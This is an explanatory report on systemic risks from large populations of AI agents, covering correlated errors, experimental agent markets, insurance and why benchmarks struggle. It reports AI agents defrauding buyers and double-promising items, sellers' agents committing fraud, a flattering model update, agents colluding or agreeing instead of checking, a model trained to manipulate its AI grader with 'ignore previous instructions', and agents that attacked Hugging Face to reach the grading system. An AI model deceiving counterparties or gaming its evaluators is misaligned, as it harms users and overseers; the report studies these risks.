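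Variety among agents can restore stability. If 100 of the 150 agents sell when the price falls and the other 50 buy, the falls shrink as they did with 50 sellers. This protection disappears if all 150 agents run on one model and interpret the news in the same way.

The best-documented fast loop took place in US markets on 6 May 2010, before language models could trade. Share indices had already lost more than 4% that day, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report by the SEC and a second US regulator. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

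At 2:32 p.m., a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The program was to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). This rule works well if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within moments, and they were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

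For example, if this back-and-forth trading raises the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program's sales rise from 900 a minute to 2,700, although nobody new wants to own the contracts. The fall also spread to individual shares, because traders who exploit price gaps between markets bought E-Minis and sold shares. A five-second halt in E-Mini trading stopped the cycle.

No single participant explains the crash. The investor's order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded that day as they had on the three days before. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement from a commissioner at one of the two regulators, also concluded that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to a nervous market in which sellers were already struggling to find buyers. Testing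 any of these programs the day before would have shown ordinary behaviour.

A loop among language-model agents would probably be slower, since such agents often take seconds or longer to decide, and this would give people more time to notice. But the agents respond to text, so a false report could set off reactions in many markets at once. An agent might also recognise that something is wrong and stop trading, which is sensible for one agent but leaves a market without buyers if thousands of copies do it together.

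Recovery would also be harder. An exchange can halt trading, and investigators used exchange records to reconstruct the 2010 crash second by second. Agents that deal with one another across the open internet have no common exchange that can halt their transactions and no common record of them. Share prices can rebound within minutes, but agents may also have cancelled contracts, shipped goods or deleted files, and those actions can be harder to reverse.

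### When many agents share one model

Checking one agent's work with several others is a natural safeguard, but it depends on the agents making different mistakes. Suppose five agents check an invoice for fraud, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{5-k} \approx 0.0086,$$

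or less than 1% of the time.

Now suppose the agents run on the same model, and 5% of invoices contain a trick that fools it every time. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so on the other 95% of invoices its error rate must be about 5.3%. On those invoices the majority is wrong only 0.13% of the time. The total is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0013 \approx 0.051,$$

about six times as high as before. Adding more agents barely helps. A group of 101 independent agents would practically never be wrong, but 101 copies with the shared blind spot would still be wrong 5% of the time. Nobody could see this from the agents' individual error rates, which are 10% in both cases.

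When a few companies supply most of the models, agents are more likely to share errors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, reports that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Its mild example of a shared fault is a 2025 update that OpenAI made to GPT-4o to make it more agreeable. OpenAI found that the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and reversed the update a week later.

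They also describe reasons why one fault need not affect everything. Each provider offers several kinds of model, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. But a backup helps more with an outage than with a wrong answer, because the application has to detect the error before it can switch. If models from different providers have learned the same mistake, switching won't correct it.

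### How errors build up in shared information

Agents that rely on one another's output can lower its quality even if no agent gets worse. Suppose agents write summaries, and an agent that starts from a correct statement garbles it 2% of the time. A share $r$ of what they read comes from earlier agents, and the rest comes from reliable originals. Nobody corrects errors. If $e_t$ is the share of wrong statements in round $t$, then

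$$e_{t+1} = r\,e_t + 0.02\,(1 - r\,e_t).$$

The first term is the errors the agents inherit, and the second is the errors they add. The share eventually settles at $0.02/(1 - 0.98\,r)$.

| Share of reading that comes from other agents | Wrong statements after one round | Wrong statements in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2% | 16.9% |
| 100% | 2% | 100% |

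A one-round test would give the same result in all four cases. In later rounds, the result depends on how much the agents still read from outside their own group. Real agents sometimes catch errors, which would lower these figures, but agreement can stop them from checking. Trout and colleagues cite a study in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. Instead of verifying this independently, they agreed with each other and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing.

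### What happens in experimental markets

Several groups have built markets to see what agents do in practice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first large ones, built by Microsoft researchers and a colleague at Arizona State University. Reports of longer experiments followed in 2026. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' real belongings. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated competing shops and a used-car market, and *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace similar to eBay.

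| Experiment | Agents in one market | Models | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 33 customers and 99 businesses, or 100 and 300 | Nine compared | No simulated days; five runs |
| Anthropic | 69 | Two, mixed in half the markets | One real week; four parallel markets |
| Karten and colleagues, shops | 5 firms, with 50 scripted consumers | Three, one per market | 365 simulated days |
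| Karten and colleagues, cars | 12 sellers and 12 buyers | One for sellers; three compared for buyers | 50 rounds |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 | Five tested, at most two per market | 30 simulated days, then 7 more |

None of these markets was large, varied and long-lasting at once. The one with 400 agents had no history, and the one that lasted a simulated year had only five firms, all running on the same model.

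In the Microsoft market, customers' agents looked for a restaurant or contractor that met all of a customer's requirements at the lowest price. When the search tool gave them the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search tool, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

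Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of business. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If this carried over to a real economy, businesses would gain more from faster replies than from better food or lower prices. But the agents in the experiment couldn't learn from earlier purchases, and the models tested are now old.

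In the simulated shops, a loop ran over months instead of minutes. Five firms sold the same product, and each consumer bought from the cheapest firm it could see. When consumers compared three firms, 87% of the firms running on Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% on GPT-5.4 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The failed firms had undercut one another until they were selling below cost. In the Gemini markets, the survivor then raised its price to more than three times the cost.

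Each percentage comes from only three runs, in which 13, 10 and 0 of 15 firms went bankrupt. Karten and colleagues also tried instructing some firms to keep prices above the cost of the product. This worked well when consumers saw only one firm. When consumers saw all five, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five had the instruction. A price slightly above the cost of the product may be too low to cover a firm's daily overheads.

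Karten and colleagues compare these collapses to the 2010 crash. In both, participants react to one another in ways that make sense individually, but the crash reversed within minutes, while a price war can drive firms out permanently. A price war may also be easier to interrupt, since the owners of a real shop would have weeks to notice that it was losing money.

### Promises, prices and winners

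The second-hand marketplace comes closest to a lasting economy, because ownership, ratings and unfinished deals carry over from day to day. Wang and colleagues first let 100 agents trade for 30 simulated days in each of three markets, with a different model running the agents in each. They then copied each market 15 times, once for each combination of five tested models and three sets of instructions, and ran the 45 copies for another week. In each copy, the tested model controlled 20 of the agents.

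Under ordinary instructions, every tested model tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Each conversation may look reasonable on its own, and the problem appears only when someone compares them. The simulated platform doesn't reserve an item after a seller accepts an offer, and a simple rule change to do so would prevent many of these conflicts. Every model made more such attempts when given sales targets with deadlines, but the number of agreed deals also rose by about a third, from 1,457 to 1,921. The raw count of attempts therefore doesn't show how much more careless the agents became.

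When users told their agents to exploit other traders, the share of agreed sales that went through with a missing or overstated item rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from goods the sellers never had. An owner who looked only at completed sales and income would see an improvement. But the 15.4% under ordinary instructions is in some ways more worrying, because nobody had told those agents to exploit anyone.

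Other experiments suggest that markets of AI agents do not yet work as well as markets of people. In a double auction, both buyers and sellers post offers. When the traders are human, prices usually move quickly to the level where supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices moved towards that level less reliably when the traders were language-model agents.

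Influence can also concentrate in a few sellers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied services such as car repairs, where the customer can't tell which repair is necessary. Customers looked mainly at prices, and single sellers attracted the vast majority of them. Sellers also got away with widespread fraud. *Market-Bench* (2026) also found a "winner-take-most" pattern among 20 agents, although its market lasted only six time steps.

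Similar buyers are one possible cause of market concentration. Suppose one shop is slightly better than another. A hundred people with different tastes and habits might split 55 to 45 between them, but a hundred agents that weigh the evidence identically will all choose the same shop. A small difference in quality, or in how the shops describe themselves, can then put one of them out of business.

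Differences between agents create another kind of inequality. Anthropic gave agents representing 69 employees $100 each to spend and let them negotiate without human help. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 sales worth just over $4,000. In two of the other three markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic revealed which model they had only at the end. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller, and the median price across all markets was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4). The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and strangers might bargain harder or complain sooner.

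### Proposals for governing the whole economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that society should design agent markets instead of letting them appear by accident. The paper classifies agent economies by whether they are planned and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect current trends to lead to a vast, unplanned and highly permeable economy. They propose auctions in which agents start with equal budgets, markets organised around public goals, and shared systems for identity, reputation and accountability.

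Separating an agent market from the human economy limits damage, but a completely sealed market could do little of the work that people want from agents, because booking a table or selling a bicycle affects the human economy. Equal budgets would not guarantee equal outcomes. All the participants in Anthropic's experiment started with $100, and those with the stronger model still got better deals.

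*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) considers how an economy of agents might acquire abilities that no member has. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do most intellectual work. The paper argues that AGI could instead first appear as a "patchwork" of more limited agents with complementary skills. One agent might find information, another analyse it and a third write software. A safety rule that applied only to individual models above some level of ability would miss the network. The paper proposes supervising transactions between agents through controlled markets, records that auditors can check, and limits on how agents connect.

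*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) supports part of this argument. It describes markets in which agents bid to contribute to a task. One market made up only of the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite recovered 82% of the accuracy that users would gain by switching from that model to the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents' work cost about a twentieth as much as the larger model's. Organisation can therefore replace some of a bigger model's ability. But the market still did worse than the larger model, and the experimenters set its tasks. Connecting many agents is also not enough on its own, since the discussions on MoltBook rarely solved anything.

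*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human creators and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure on institutions to look after people weakens, and votes and consumer choice may lose practical force. These effects can reinforce one another, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence politics. People could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden takeover by AI.

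Reliable AI assistants could help people foresee this and try to prevent it, but they would not necessarily remove the pressure to compete. A company might understand the long-run danger and still replace its staff because its rivals are doing so.

Another objection is that people can keep power without being economically necessary. Pensioners vote, and shareholders receive dividends without working for the company. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, although its government came to depend less on taxing ordinary work. These examples show that good institutions can survive even when citizens lose bargaining power, but the institutions developed while governments still needed most of their citizens. The argument that people would lose power also has no agreed measure or timetable, so it is hard to say what would count against it. Falling employment would not confirm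 it if people kept their incomes and political influence.

### How insurers treat losses with a common cause

Insurers need to know whether AI failures are likely to happen separately or together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. The average annual loss is $10 million. If the failures are independent, the total will exceed $30 million in fewer than one year in a million, so an insurer with $30 million in reserve would almost always survive. If all the failures come from one shared model, the average loss is the same, but each year there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, which would bankrupt that insurer.

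Insurers call this accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues describe three ways it can arise among AI agents. Many companies may depend on the same supplier, such as a model provider or one of the three cloud companies that host about 60% of the agent economy's computing. The same outside event may harm separate systems, such as a court ruling that expands liability or an attack that works on nearly every model. Finally, interactions between agents may create losses that nobody could trace to a shared supplier or event. Trout and colleagues consider these interactions tragically understudied and guess that no more than 50 people in the world work on them full-time.

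For now, insurers control these losses mainly by refusing to cover some of them, such as large outages at model providers, and by limiting payments to tens of millions of dollars per policy. The companies that use the agents bear the excluded losses. Much of the risk also remains hidden, because more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in older kinds of policy that neither mention AI nor charge for it.

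Trout and colleagues want insurers to map which companies depend on which models, estimate losses in detailed disaster scenarios, and support research on "circuit breakers" that would slow or isolate groups of agents when they behave abnormally. They think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates. They expect governments to provide most of the money for the largest disasters.

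Many of the paper's contributors would benefit from such a market. The lead author and several others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains one of the safety standards that the paper compares, a conflict the paper discloses. Other contributors work for insurers, brokers and AI developers. The paper cites forecasts for the size of the agent economy that range from about a hundred billion dollars to several trillion. Its case for urgent investment depends partly on those forecasts, though its description of shared suppliers does not. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected behaviour among groups of agents has not yet caused a catastrophic loss, so insurers have no claims history from which to estimate how often one might happen.

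## Why do these risks resist benchmarking?

Insurers have no claims history for losses caused by groups of AI agents, and no benchmark can yet serve as a substitute. Building such a benchmark faces seven obstacles. Some are financial, others would remain however much money testers had, and one concerns access.

| Obstacle | Risks it affects most | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The property belongs to a population and its rules | All three | Principle |
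| People don't agree on the right answer | Collective agency | Principle, though conventions help with the other two risks |
| The number of possible populations explodes | Large economies | Cost |
| One run is one observation | All three | Cost |
| The effect may take longer than the models last | Selection | Partly cost, partly principle |
| No one can see all the agents | Large economies and selection | Access |
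| Agents, owners and markets adapt to the test | All three | Principle |

### Scoring a model or a population

A benchmark normally scores a model on the assumption that the score is informative wherever people use the model. In the arithmetic markets, populations that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at 94% accuracy under one payment rule and 10% under the other. Each figure measures a population under a particular payment rule, so neither is a score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself.

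A tester can partly get around this by keeping a fixed set of background agents and swapping in the one under test. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing each agent with varied partners, because one that does well among partners with similar aims may not withstand malicious ones. But the score still depends on the background agents. The driving model that pulls over to the right for an ambulance would presumably do well among copies of itself and badly among models that pull over to the left.

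An agent's environment can also change while the agent stays the same. In their framework for the Australian government, the Gradient Institute's researchers point out that companies may build and test customer-facing agents assuming that the customer is a person. As customers start to send their own agents, those tests become less representative of real interactions.

Nobody can remove this obstacle for a ranking of models. It matters much less to someone who wants to know whether the marketplace they run is safe, because the test should cover that marketplace's particular population and rules. However, the result may not hold in another marketplace.

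### The missing answer key

Group behaviour often has no answer key. For example, a tester can't score restraint without first deciding whose interests count. In GovSim, agents succeed if they limit their catch so that the fish survive, but sellers who limit supply in the same way to keep prices up are running a cartel.

A convention would solve much of the problem for slow selection. For example, testers could agree to track accuracy and count a fall of five percentage points as a failure. Losses in an agent economy can often be measured in money, although people may still disagree about how far above cost a fair price can be. Collective agency is harder to benchmark because several goals can fit the same behaviour, and testers can't decide by convention which goal will predict what the group does next.

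When a test has no answer key, testers often use a language model as the judge. The Gradient Institute's researchers warn that the judge may make the same mistakes as the agents or agree with them too readily. A high score might then mean only that the judge missed the same errors the agents did.

Safety benchmarks can rank models differently even when they test better-understood risks. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.10, so the rankings agreed no better than random ones would (p = 0.94). The benchmarks covered three different risks: harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and harmful ways of pursuing a goal. A model could be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding another, so the disagreement doesn't prove that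 any of the benchmarks is faulty, but it does mean that "safe" had no single meaning across them. None of the three risks was specific to groups of agents.

### Ten million populations

Suppose a platform has 20 agents and each can be any of ten types. If all that matters is how many agents of each type are present, the number of different populations is

$$\binom{20+10-1}{10-1} = \binom{29}{9} = 10{,}015{,}005.$$

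With 1,000 agents, the number is about $2.9 \times 10^{21}$. Counting the possible connections between agents adds far more. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and if each pair either can or cannot exchange messages, there are more than $10^{57}$ possible networks.

A tester can sample the ten million populations instead of trying them all. If 1% are dangerous, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only one population is dangerous, the tester would need about 30 million random draws for the same chance of finding it.

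Testing small combinations can also save work. Ten types form only 55 pairs and 220 groups of three, counting those that repeat a type. If a harm arises whenever two particular types meet, 55 tests are enough to find it. But testing pairs won't reveal harms that depend on the size of the group. For instance, the groups of GPT-4o agents that De Marzo and colleagues studied could reach agreement only up to roughly 80 members, a limit that no test of a pair would have revealed.

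It is also hard to know which populations to test first. Hammond and colleagues note that the power lines most likely to bring down a grid are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded. Similarly, the biggest providers and the busiest agents may not be the best place to start.

Large agent economies have the most possible mixes of agents to test. A company testing a fixed team of five known agents for collective agency can avoid most of this problem. Selection makes the problem worse over time, because it can shift a population from a tested mix to an untested one.

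### What 299 runs would cost

A market of 1,000 agents either crashes or doesn't, so one run provides one observation of a crash, not 1,000. Scoring the agents individually doesn't help much if they influence one another. If the results of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 agents provide about as much information on the average result as

$$\frac{1000}{1 + 999 \times 0.1} \approx 10$$

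independent ones.

To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 independent runs without a failure. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. Allowing for one failure raises the requirement to 473 runs. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% or more takes 2,995 runs without a failure.

Published experiments are much smaller. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 shops, for example, had no failures in three runs, which can rule out only failure rates above 63%.

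The cost depends on how much the agents read and write. Suppose each of 1,000 agents takes 100 turns, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 1,000 on each. Each agent then reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 over a run. The table uses November 2026 list prices. The prices for GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Libnanews' *Costs of AI*, and those for the two GPT-6.2 models come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

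| Model for all 1,000 agents | Price per million tokens, read / written | One run | 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $150 | $44,850 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3,000 | $897,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $6,000 | $1,794,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $12,000 | $3,588,000 |

A large laboratory or a government could afford any of these. By comparison, METR accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its part in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

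Discounts on reused input could lower the bill. According to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for Astra input it has stored from an earlier request. If 90% of the agents' input qualified, the 299 Astra runs would cost about $1.5 million.

Prices have also fallen quickly. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives a June price of $1 and $6 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI cut this to $0.20 and $1.20 at the end of July. The same 299 runs would have cost about $478,000 on that model in June, $96,000 after the cut, and $45,000 on its successor in November. Hammond and colleagues called experiments with many copies of a model "very expensive" in February 2025. Whether that is still true depends heavily on which model the tester needs, and a result from the cheapest model may not carry over to the one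 people deploy.

More interaction can still make the test unaffordable. If every agent read everything the other 999 wrote, it would take in about a million tokens each turn, enough to fill the context window of a model such as Claude Fable 5.2. The 299 runs on Astra would then cost about $240 million. Testing for slow change is also expensive. If each run in the table represents a day of trading, watching selection for a year would raise the cost on GPT-6.2 Sol from $897,000 to about $327 million. Each of these sums would pay for testing only one of the ten million populations, or one way of sampling from them.

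### Effects that outlast the models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of how capable language models are. The top model on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A company that replaces its weakest sales agents once a month would complete only one or two rounds of selection in seven weeks. In Lo and Zhao's model, populations took hundreds of generations to approach their long-run state.

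A model can stay in use after it loses the top spot, however. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and won't retire it for at least a year, according to TecAdmin. A result may therefore describe the best available model for only about seven weeks, while a population of agents may keep running on that model for longer.

Selection can also continue when a company changes models, because the company can keep the prompts and tools that won earlier rounds. Test results for the old model would be out of date, but the effects of past selection would persist to the extent that the new model responds to the old prompts in the same way. If it responds differently, the new model doesn't inherit the selected behavior, and selection can't build on it.

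Simulation can run a year of trading in much less time, so part of this obstacle is the cost of running simulations. But simulation can't speed up real people's decisions about which agents to keep, or reliably predict how they will react to products that don't exist yet. The Gradient Institute's researchers give the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers may be competing for the same scarce slots with new strategies, so a result that was accurate at the time of the test may no longer apply.

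### Agents that nobody can see together

A company can log everything its own agents do and still not see the pattern they form with other companies' agents. If ten sellers' agents all learn that every price cut provokes another and stop cutting prices, each owner will see only a sensible pricing decision. Measuring the group's behavior may require information that Hammond and colleagues note is unavailable to outside researchers and rival model providers. They also expect concerns about commercial secrets to discourage developers from testing their agents together.

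A marketplace operator can see every offer because they all pass through its systems, but no one has a comparable view of the open internet. Even counting the agents there is difficult. When MoltBook had more than 1.5 million agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, according to the Gradient Institute's researchers.

Poor access also limits what a test can measure. A tester can find out what an agent is *able* to do by giving it a task, but finding out what it *tends* to do in deployment requires knowing what it will encounter there, including other agents. The less testers know about those agents, the more they are limited to measuring ability.

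A law or a contract could remove much of this obstacle, unlike the others. Governments could require companies to report what their agents do, and marketplaces could make joint testing a condition of entry, but neither measure would cover agents whose owners stay anonymous.

### Adapting to the test

Hammond and colleagues give a small example of a model responding to how a tester scores it. They trained Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, on 120 invented documents that mentioned tricks for manipulating language models, such as telling them to ignore previous instructions and output 1000. They then asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. Llama tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another language model would score the reviews, but never when told that people would.

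The training documents planted the trick, so 4% is not an estimate for ordinary models. But as far as anyone has reported, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such documents. Nearly all the agents in the investigators' sample were seeking the grading system or information about it.

Owners can weaken a test without any cunning on the agents' part. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agents would collude in deployment, and a test catches 80% of these and never flags an honest agent. On the first attempt, 20 of the colluding agents pass, and they make up 2.2% of all approved agents. Now suppose owners reword each prompt that fails and try again, up to five attempts in all. If the rewording changes only the luck of the draw, the number that pass is

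$$100 \times (1 - 0.8^5) \approx 67,$$

or 6.9% of approved agents. Nobody set out to deceive the tester, but repeated attempts tripled the share of colluders.

Limiting retries and keeping test questions secret would help with that problem. These measures would help less with hidden abilities. A single example can show that an agent has an ability, but a test can't show that the ability is absent if the agent or its owner has a reason to hide it.

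Markets also change as their participants adapt to one another. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so in theory bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Hammond and colleagues cite work showing that automated bidders that keep adjusting to one another may never settle on those honest bids. Testing the auction with bidders whose strategies are fixed would not reveal this problem.

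### How ecology, epidemiology and finance cope

Ecologists, epidemiologists and bank regulators face most of the same obstacles. They can't fully see the populations they study, events rarely repeat under identical conditions, and people change their behaviour when they hear the results. They still produce measurements used to set fishing quotas, plan vaccinations and decide how much capital banks must hold. On this view, the obstacles rule out a universal score for models but still allow useful measurement.

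The objection is largely right. These fields mostly measure one quantity in one named population, then measure it again later. But their methods are hard to apply to AI because they depend on conditions that groups of agents often don't meet.

AI agents are hard to count because they lack stable identities. An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching 100, marking them and putting them back. If 10 of the next 100 she catches have marks, about a tenth of the lake's fish are marked, so there are roughly 1,000. This works only if fish keep their marks, few enter or leave in the meantime, and marked fish are as easy to catch as the rest. An AI agent can lose its mark by changing its account name, and its owner can launch a thousand copies overnight. If half the marked agents had changed names, the observer would recognise only five in the second sample and estimate a population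 of 2,000 instead of 1,000. A reliable system of agent identities would give observers stable individuals to count.

Epidemiologists can estimate a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, without predicting who will infect whom. If it is 3 when nobody is immune, and people mix evenly, an outbreak can't grow once more than $1 - 1/3$, or about 67%, of the population is immune. The same method should work for malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, because a tester can define a case as an agent that carries out the instruction. It works badly for collective agency, because nobody has a test that shows whether a group has it.

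Measuring growth by counting cases also requires a steady reporting rate, though not complete reporting. If doctors always report one case in ten, a rise from 100 cases to 300 appears as 10 to 30, and the growth rate is correct. If they start reporting one in five halfway through, the count goes from 10 to 60, and the outbreak seems to have grown sixfold when it only tripled. For AI agents, the Gradient Institute's researchers say that public databases record mainly dramatic failures, while companies tend to keep subtler ones to themselves. A rise in reported incidents might therefore reflect more failures, more publicity or more agents, and without a steady reporting rate we can't tell which.

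Financial stress tests also lack an answer key, so regulators set their own. They write a scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculate whether each bank would still have enough capital. A bank with $10 billion in capital that would lose $7 billion and must keep at least $4 billion would be $1 billion short. Regulators don't need to know how likely the recession is, and they can change the scenario each time so that banks can't prepare for only one. But they do need a list of the banks, the legal power to see their accounts, a common unit for losses and a minimum they can enforce. The open agent economy has none of these. A single marketplace could already have most of them, since its operator knows the sellers' accounts, records sales in money and can suspend anyone who breaks its rules.

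Even under these conditions, a pass can mislead. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, and the country needed an international rescue that November. A stress test covers only the scenarios its designers choose, which is a serious limitation when the worry is a group goal or market failure that nobody has thought of.

AI researchers do have one advantage over all three fields, because a tester with access to the agents can copy an entire population, change one thing and run it again. An ecologist can't return a lake to its state last spring and try a different fishing rule, and an epidemiologist can't release the same disease in 299 identical cities.

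## What can simulation and observation show in place of a benchmark?

Testers can study a particular population of agents without ranking models. They can simulate it and change one condition at a time, or observe a real population without controlling its conditions. A simulation may leave out something that matters in deployment, while an observer often can't tell what caused a change, or even whether an agent or a person is acting.

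### Hundreds of strategies written in advance

Large simulations need a lot of computation, mainly because every agent calls its language model at every step. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having models write complete strategies beforehand. A model first described a strategy in ordinary English, then turned it into a short program, and the programs played the games.

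The experimenters asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for two kinds of strategy, "Collective" (requested with words such as "altruistic") and "Selfish". They collected 512 of each kind from each model for each of three games. These 9,216 programs took about 18,400 calls to the models. Four games with 256 players would have needed more calls than that if the agents had consulted their models in every round.

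Each game lasts 20 rounds, and players see how many others cooperated but not which ones. In the public goods game, players keep one unit or contribute it, and the game doubles the contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gains two units if at least half the players contribute, and those who don't contribute keep an extra unit. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource, and they destroy it for good if they all harvest heavily in any one round.

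Willis and colleagues first mixed each model's Collective and Selfish programs in groups of 4 to 256. Results from small groups sometimes predicted results from large ones poorly. Gemini's programs managed the common pool well in groups of four, whatever the mix, but even all-Collective groups of 64 scored no higher than halfway between the worst and best possible results. No model was the most robust in every game.

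They then simulated 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. After each generation of games, every user looked at one random other user and might copy that user's choices. The probability of copying was 50% if the two were equally successful, and rose to only 73% if the other user was more successful by the largest possible margin. The table gives averages across 100 runs, each measured at the end of 2,000 generations, on a scale from 0% (worst possible result) to 100% (best possible).

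| Game | Result, groups of 4 | Result, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Random changes in the simulation favour neither attitude, so about half the users would be Collective if success made no difference. In large groups, the share was far lower in every game. One reason is that groups made up entirely of Collective users do well and other users copy their members, but large groups are rarely all Collective. If half the population were Collective, one in 16 groups of four would be all Collective, but practically no groups of 64 would be.

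Part of the collapse also comes from the games' incentives. A player who contributes one unit to the public good gets half of it back in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. That drop would probably affect any model that responds to incentives.

Willis and colleagues say their results show where selection pushes a population but don't forecast any deployment. In their model, users have no brand loyalty and can switch freely. The programs can't communicate, and they are anonymous, so they can't build reputations. They can't reconsider a strategy as a language model can when it reads a new message. The method can therefore reveal selection among the kinds of agent an experimenter listed, and failures that appear only in larger groups, but not goals that agents develop by talking to one another.

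### Unfamiliar partners

An agent may cooperate well in a test only because it has practised with the other agents there. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) addressed this problem before language-model agents became common. The researchers tested agents that learned by trial and error in small simulated worlds. The agents could practise in each world without limit, but the test included "background" agents they had never met. The score was the tested agents' average reward. Melting Pot had more than 80 such scenarios, with two to 16 players each.

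The method varies how common the tested agents are. In *resident* mode they outnumber the strangers, and in *visitor* mode they are the minority. In *universalisation* mode every player is a copy of the same tested agent.

Testing in only one mode can miss a failure. Visitor mode would expose the clash between the two driving models that blocked the ambulance. Universalisation mode would expose the problem with the assistant that reserves every table in town, since this causes trouble only when many people use such an assistant.

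Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped less well with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own individual reward. They also designed the test to favour generalists by drawing the tested agents independently, so that a team can't depend on a fixed division of labour. A closely coordinated team, which is a natural candidate for collective agency, may therefore get a low score.

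Newcomers can also score highly while harming the background agents, because the score leaves out the background agents' rewards. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring those rewards separately to detect such harm. This measure may be more useful for safety than the score.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the same procedure, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests how agents adapt in social dilemmas in open-ended environments. For language models, the closest successor is a 2024 contest that Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted agents without knowing the situations or partners the agents would face. In one game, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and in another, workers decide whether to strike.

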